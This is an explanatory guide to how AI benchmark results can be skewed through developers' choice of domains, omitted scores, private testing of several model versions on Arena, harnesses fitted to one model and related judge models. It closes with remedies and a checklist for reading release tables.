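Ranking models by how often they beat each other, as HELM does, avoids comparing points between domains, but adding another model can change the order of two models whose scores stay the same. Models A and B each win two domains and tie in science, so they start level. If we add a Model C that scores 69% in every domain, Model A beats it in three domains and Model B beats it in four, which puts Model B ahead. If Model C instead scores 75% in every domain, Model A beats it in two domains and Model B beats it in none, so Model A moves ahead.

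Zhang and Hardt relate this to Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting systems, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three of each, no method that uses only the rankings can always meet all of these conditions: no single task dictates the result, a model that wins every task ranks higher overall, and adding other models never changes the order of two existing ones. Among 11 suites that rank by wins, diversity and sensitivity had a weaker correlation of 0.61. In more than half of these suites, adding a well-chosen set of weaker models could move a leading model by at least half of the possible range.

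A benchmark builder can sometimes drop tasks without changing the ranking much. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, selected five of 112 datasets for classifying time series and obtained a ranking that correlated at 0.95 with the full one. With 30 datasets for recommender systems, however, careful selection was hardly better than choosing at random. Even when the correlation over a whole list of models is high, the ranking can put close competitors in the wrong order, and those comparisons matter most to somebody choosing a model.

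Making the ranking more stable is therefore a poor reason to remove a domain whose results differ from the others. Dropping law and medicine would secure Model A's lead over Model B, but it would also hide the domains where Model A scores lower. The builder can instead report that the two models are tied overall and publish the domain scores with their error margins. Model A's 20-point lead in mathematics and Model B's 18-point lead in law are statistically significant after allowing for five comparisons, while the 10-point gaps in programming and medicine could be due to chance.

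## How a choice of domains can favour one model

Of the ten possible selections of three domains, five favour Model A and four favour Model B, so each developer could announce a lead using correct figures. Model A's developer could report mathematics, programming and science, where Model A averages 80.0% and Model B 70.0%. Model B's developer could report science, law and medicine, where Model B averages 69.3% and Model A 60.0%.

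A reader can calculate how large a lead in the omitted domains would reverse an announced result. Model A leads by a total of 30 points over the three domains its developer chose, so Model B would need an average lead of more than 15 points in law and medicine to win over all five. Model B's average lead there is 14, so Model A stays narrowly ahead. In the other announcement, Model B leads by a total of 28 points, so Model A would need an average lead of more than 14 points in mathematics and programming. Its average lead there is 15, so the ranking reverses.

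Developers have less scope to pick favourable domains when they report more of them. If both developers had to report four of the five domains, the largest lead that Model A's developer could show would fall from 10.0 points to 5.0, and Model B's from 9.3 to 4.5.

### Six routes and the signs they leave

A comparison can favour one model even when the list of domains looks fair. The table lists six ways this can happen without bad intent, with Model A as the favoured model.

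| Route | Example | Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing domains after seeing the scores | The developer announces the three domains where Model A does best | The list changes from release to release, and the lead shrinks when outsiders add domains | Customers work mainly in those domains |
| Omitting a weak domain | The release table has no law score | A blank where rivals or the developer's previous model have a score | The test is saturated, expensive or unsuitable |
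| Building one's own benchmark | The developer writes the law test | Model A does much better on it than on outsiders' law tests | No suitable test existed |
| Tuning for the expected suite | The developer trains Model A on exam-style questions | Model A loses more than its rivals on new items or formats | The training also helps customers |
| Using a harness fitted to one model | The developer refines the prompts and tools for Model A only | Model A loses more than its rivals in a common harness | Customers get the same prompts and tools |
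| Grading with a related judge model | A model from the same family grades the legal memos | Model A's lead shrinks when people or unrelated judges grade the same answers | The related judge is more accurate |

Readers can see blanks and changing lists in published tables, but they usually need further tests to detect the other signs. Choosing domains after seeing the scores may leave no visible sign. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of datasets for classifying series of measurements, demonstrates this with a deliberately useless method that throws away the first quarter of every series. The method beat the standard one on all twenty hand-picked datasets, although results on the whole collection confirmed that it was a bad idea. A reader who saw only the twenty results could not have known whether the researchers chose the datasets before or after computing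 them.

### How far selection can go in forecasting

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how many forecasting methods could be made to look best by choosing which datasets to test them on. They ranked 13 methods by their errors on 13 datasets (the paper's own list has 14), covering subjects such as tourism and road traffic. They then looked for the selections of datasets on which each method ranked highest.

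Depending on which four datasets were chosen, 46% of the methods (six of the 13) could come first and 77% could finish in the top three. The paper describes four as the usual number of datasets in the field. With three datasets, the figures rose to 54% and 92%. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. One method, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and a researcher could still have presented it as the best by selecting five datasets.

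These figures describe what selection could achieve, not how often researchers do it. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for any choice of a few unrepresentative datasets, whether deliberate or random. The percentages are probably too high for language models, whose rankings agree more from one test to another. In Epoch AI's data, the median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. It would therefore be hard to find three domains in which a weak language model came first. Selection could more easily favour one of the leading models, since six different models led the nine evaluations in version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index.

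### What developers highlight

Baack and colleagues recorded which benchmarks 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four Chinese companies, highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of these releases, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark. Of the 231 benchmarks mentioned, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases, the tenth most common in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%, so two announcements may have few tests in common.

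The percentages of tests used by only one developer or in only one release make the field look somewhat more fragmented than it is, because a test that one company used once counts as much as AIME 2025. The study also counts generators of images, audio and video as models, and these need different tests from a chatbot.

Developers also gave the same test different labels. The LiveCodeBench paper describes it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first called it coding and later "cost-efficient intelligence", and Alibaba placed it under instructions, post-training and text. Such labels can cause one ability to be counted as two domains. If Model A's developer reported a second programming test as "reasoning", and each model scored the same on it as on the first, Model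 A's average lead across the six apparent domains would be 2.0 points instead of 0.4.

Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks and then used them to evaluate their own models. Nineteen of those 36 came out in 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made. Baack and colleagues did not compare scores, so their study cannot show whether these tests favoured their makers, though a developer's involvement is a reason to check. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath raised the same suspicion, but GPT-5.2 Pro did no better on the problems that OpenAI could see than on those it could not.

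The study covers a single year and looks only at announcements, so a result that seems missing may be in the model card, a more technical document that developers publish alongside a model. One author labelled what each benchmark measures, and the others reviewed the labels and discussed unclear cases. A second independent labeller might have sorted some benchmarks differently, but that would not affect the counts of how many developers and releases used each one. The counts also don't show why a developer chose a benchmark or left one out.

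### Why a score may be missing

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists several possible reasons for a missing score. The test may not apply to the model, or the developer may not have run it, may have kept the result private or may have left it out for strategic reasons. Public records rarely show which reason is right.

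Saturation explains many missing scores. In August 2026, none of the four frontier models surveyed had a published score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. A table with only those two tests would have made it look like a frontier model. But on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it scored 11.2%, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. Sarvam published that lower score too, so it was not hiding the difference. In this case, the frontier developers left out old tests whose results would have told readers little.

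A small developer may also skip a benchmark because of its cost. One run of FrontierMath Erdős costs $20,400 per model at the full budget of $300 per conjecture, and the developer may prefer to spend that money on training.

A model can be strong in a domain even when some of its scores there are missing. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in the survey on SWE-bench Pro, at 79.2%, but Agarwal and Jain found no published scores for it on three other programming tests. Ranking models only by their number of first places would have underrated it at programming.

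Saturation is a poor explanation for leaving out a test on which leading models still score around 60%. If the developer also reported a score on that test for its previous model, and rivals still report theirs, readers have good reason to ask for the missing score.

### Choosing among versions of a model

Developers can also choose which version of a model to enter. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns its visitors' votes into ratings. On its scale, a model rated d points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%.

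*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the rating of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

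Arena pointed out in its published reply that the identical copies' margins of error overlap. Each margin was about 20 points either way, so the 17-point difference could easily be due to chance. But a developer that is allowed to publish the higher of the two ratings still benefits from that chance difference.

That gain depends on how noisy the ratings are. If several versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of s, the highest rating is on average too high by 0.56s with two versions, 1.54s with ten and 2.25s with 50. The identical copies had standard errors of about 10 points, which gives gains of about 6, 15 and 22 points. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, which fits a standard error of about 5. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that criticises the paper's simulation, adds that this gain shrinks towards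 zero as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their simulation, about 100 points with ten versions in one passage and about 50 points with 20 versions in another. The two figures are inconsistent, since testing more versions should increase the gain. Luck alone could not produce either figure at the noise levels above, so the versions in the simulation must have differed in their true ratings. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. It also argued that helping developers find their best version is part of a leaderboard's purpose.

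Arena's argument is reasonable if readers want to know which model visitors prefer. It is weaker if they treat the ranking as a measure of general capability, because the version that wins the most votes may not be the best at law or mathematics. For example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that the leaderboard's operators called "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and then arranged to add the publicly downloadable version.

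Developers can also use visitors' requests to tune their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data. In an experiment, they kept the amount of training fixed and raised Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70%. This increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test in the style of Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a judge model instead of human voters, so the experiment cannot show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard.

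The two sides also gave different figures for the share of data that goes to open models, probably because they counted different models as open. Arena put the share at 40.9% and disputed a figure of 8.8%. The paper's figure, 8.9% in the full version, covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to Arena's total.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

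Arena has since tightened some rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested before release keeps a preliminary rating until it receives enough new votes. A developer that releases a model early on the site must also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. But developers may still test several versions, and only they receive the results. Arena has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every result and allow no withdrawals.

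### A test for gaming across the field

If developers widely tune their models for the tests they publicise, or report results selectively, models should look more capable on those tests than on others. Ho and colleagues checked this with Epoch AI's collection of scores. They classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published a result on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the tests would be of similar difficulty. They then compared the nine benchmarks left in the optimised group with the ten others that had scores for the most models.

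They then estimated each model's ability separately from each group. On average, the estimates from the publicised tests were 0.12 units higher. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference is roughly a fifth of a year's progress.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two groups at random. On average, random grouping produced a difference at least as large about 22% of the time (p = 0.22). The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark anchored the scale, so the result was not statistically significant.

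With 19 benchmarks, the test could detect only a large effect. The average p-value implies that the difference would have had to be roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or about five months of progress, to reach significance. The result therefore counts against the idea that most recent progress on publicised tests is an illusion, but it cannot rule out moderate gaming.

The definition of "optimized-for" is also loose. A single published result puts a benchmark in that group for every developer, including those that ignored it. A developer can also tune for a test without publishing a score. Averaging over all models may hide heavy tuning by one company. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of its five authors, which matters because its own models are in the data.

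Claude models scored higher than predicted in programming but not on images, and Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Google and Anthropic concentrate on different abilities. A suite with many programming tests would then favour Claude, and one with many image tests would favour Gemini, even if neither company had tuned its models for particular benchmarks.

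### Harnesses and related judges

Reiter (2025) describes a case in which the harness seems to have favoured one model. Reiter reports second-hand that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. According to Reiter, OpenAI had adjusted the test in a perhaps justifiable way that made comparison with other systems meaningless.

A lower score in an outside run can also mean that the outsider's harness was poor. Running each model in both harnesses helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose Model A scores 80% in its own developer's harness and 71% in Model B's, while Model B scores 74% in its own developer's harness and 72% in Model A's. Using only its own harness, Model A's developer could report an 8-point lead for Model A, and Model B's developer a 3-point lead for Model B. With each model in its own harness, Model A leads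 by 6 points. This is the relevant comparison for someone buying finished products, as long as customers get the same settings. Different settings can change a score greatly, as GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 show.

A judge model can favour models from its own family because it may prefer answers that resemble its own in wording, structure or level of detail. It may also have learned the same errors as those models. If the judge and Model A learned the same wrong deadline for filing a claim, the judge will mark Model A's error as correct.

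To detect this bias, an evaluator can have several graders mark the same answers. Suppose that they give these average marks to the legal memos of Models A and B:

| Grader | Model A | Model B | Model A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from Model A's family | 74 | 70 | +4 |
| Judge from Model B's family | 69 | 73 | −4 |
| Experienced lawyers | 70 | 71 | −1 |

A difference in strictness cannot explain this pattern, because a stricter judge would lower both models' marks. If the lawyers' marks are right, the judge from Model A's family shifts the comparison by 5 points in Model A's favour, and the other judge shifts it by 3 points in the opposite direction. Without the lawyers' marks, we would know that the two judges' comparisons differ by 8 points but not which judge is more biased.

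OpenAI built HealthBench and supplies its judge, GPT-4.1. The judge is about as reliable as physicians, but it could still score answers from one family of models slightly too high. To check for this, an evaluator would have to compare the judge's errors on answers from OpenAI's models with its errors on answers from other companies' models.

### How well the remedies work

Fixing the suite in advance prevents developers from choosing domains based on how well their models score. However, if the list is published, developers can train for it. The organiser can reduce this risk by publishing the domains and their shares of the suite but keeping the task formats secret, or by having an outsider hold the full plan until the tests are over.

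An evaluator who runs the models independently can fill in missing scores and test every model in the same harness. Independent runs cannot undo tuning during training, and a common harness may suit one model better than another. The evaluator can report results from both the common harness and each developer's preferred one, with the cost of each.

Private items make it harder for models to memorise answers, but they don't prevent practice at the same kind of task. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and domains popular on a leaderboard. Items may also stop being private once the test begins. Singh and colleagues note that a developer that runs its model on its own servers can collect every Arena request sent to it. The same could happen with any private test run through a developer's servers, so the evaluator needs an agreement that the developer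 will not keep the items or train on them. Outsiders can't check a secret answer key, so an independent auditor should inspect a sample.

Using a panel of judges from different companies reduces each judge's influence. Suppose three judges each give models from their own family 6 extra points. Averaging their marks reduces that advantage to 2 points. But a model from a fourth company gets no extra points, so it remains at a 2-point disadvantage to its rivals. Harvey LAB-AA, whose judges come from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, could disadvantage Google's models in this way. Averaging also doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share, such as one for long answers. Having experts grade a sample of answers from every model family would reveal both problems.

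The most direct remedy for selection is full reporting, in which the developer publishes every benchmark it ran, every version it tested and a reason for each missing score. For Models A and B, this would show averages of 70.0% and 69.6% instead of a 10.0-point lead for Model A or a 9.3-point lead for Model B. However, outsiders cannot easily find out about tests that a company ran in private. The rule is easier to enforce when an outside organisation runs the tests, because it can record each one before the result is known. Singh and colleagues also suggest a public limit on how many private versions a developer can test at a time, such as three.

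The insurer in the earlier example can avoid most of these problems by running the comparison itself, using its own domain shares, harness, graders and fictional policy.

### A checklist for reading a release table

1. **Who chose the tests, and when?** A dated plan or an outsider's index is better evidence than a list that first appeared with the scores.
2. **What is missing?** Compare the table with the developer's previous release and with rivals' tables. Check whether saturation, cost or unsuitability could explain each gap.
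3. **Could the missing domains reverse the result?** If the domains count equally, add up the leads in the domains shown and divide by the number of missing domains. The rival wins overall if its average lead in the missing domains is larger than that.
4. **What does each test measure?** Look up its tasks and ignore the label in the table. Two rows may test the same ability.
5. **Who made or paid for the test?** Find out whether the developer had access to the items, and look for an outsider's test in the same domain.
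6. **Did every model have the same conditions?** Check the harness, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts, particularly if rivals' scores come from their own announcements.
7. **Who graded the answers?** If a related model did, look for grades from people or from unrelated judges.
8. **Can customers use the version that was tested?** A special version or private settings may explain the score.
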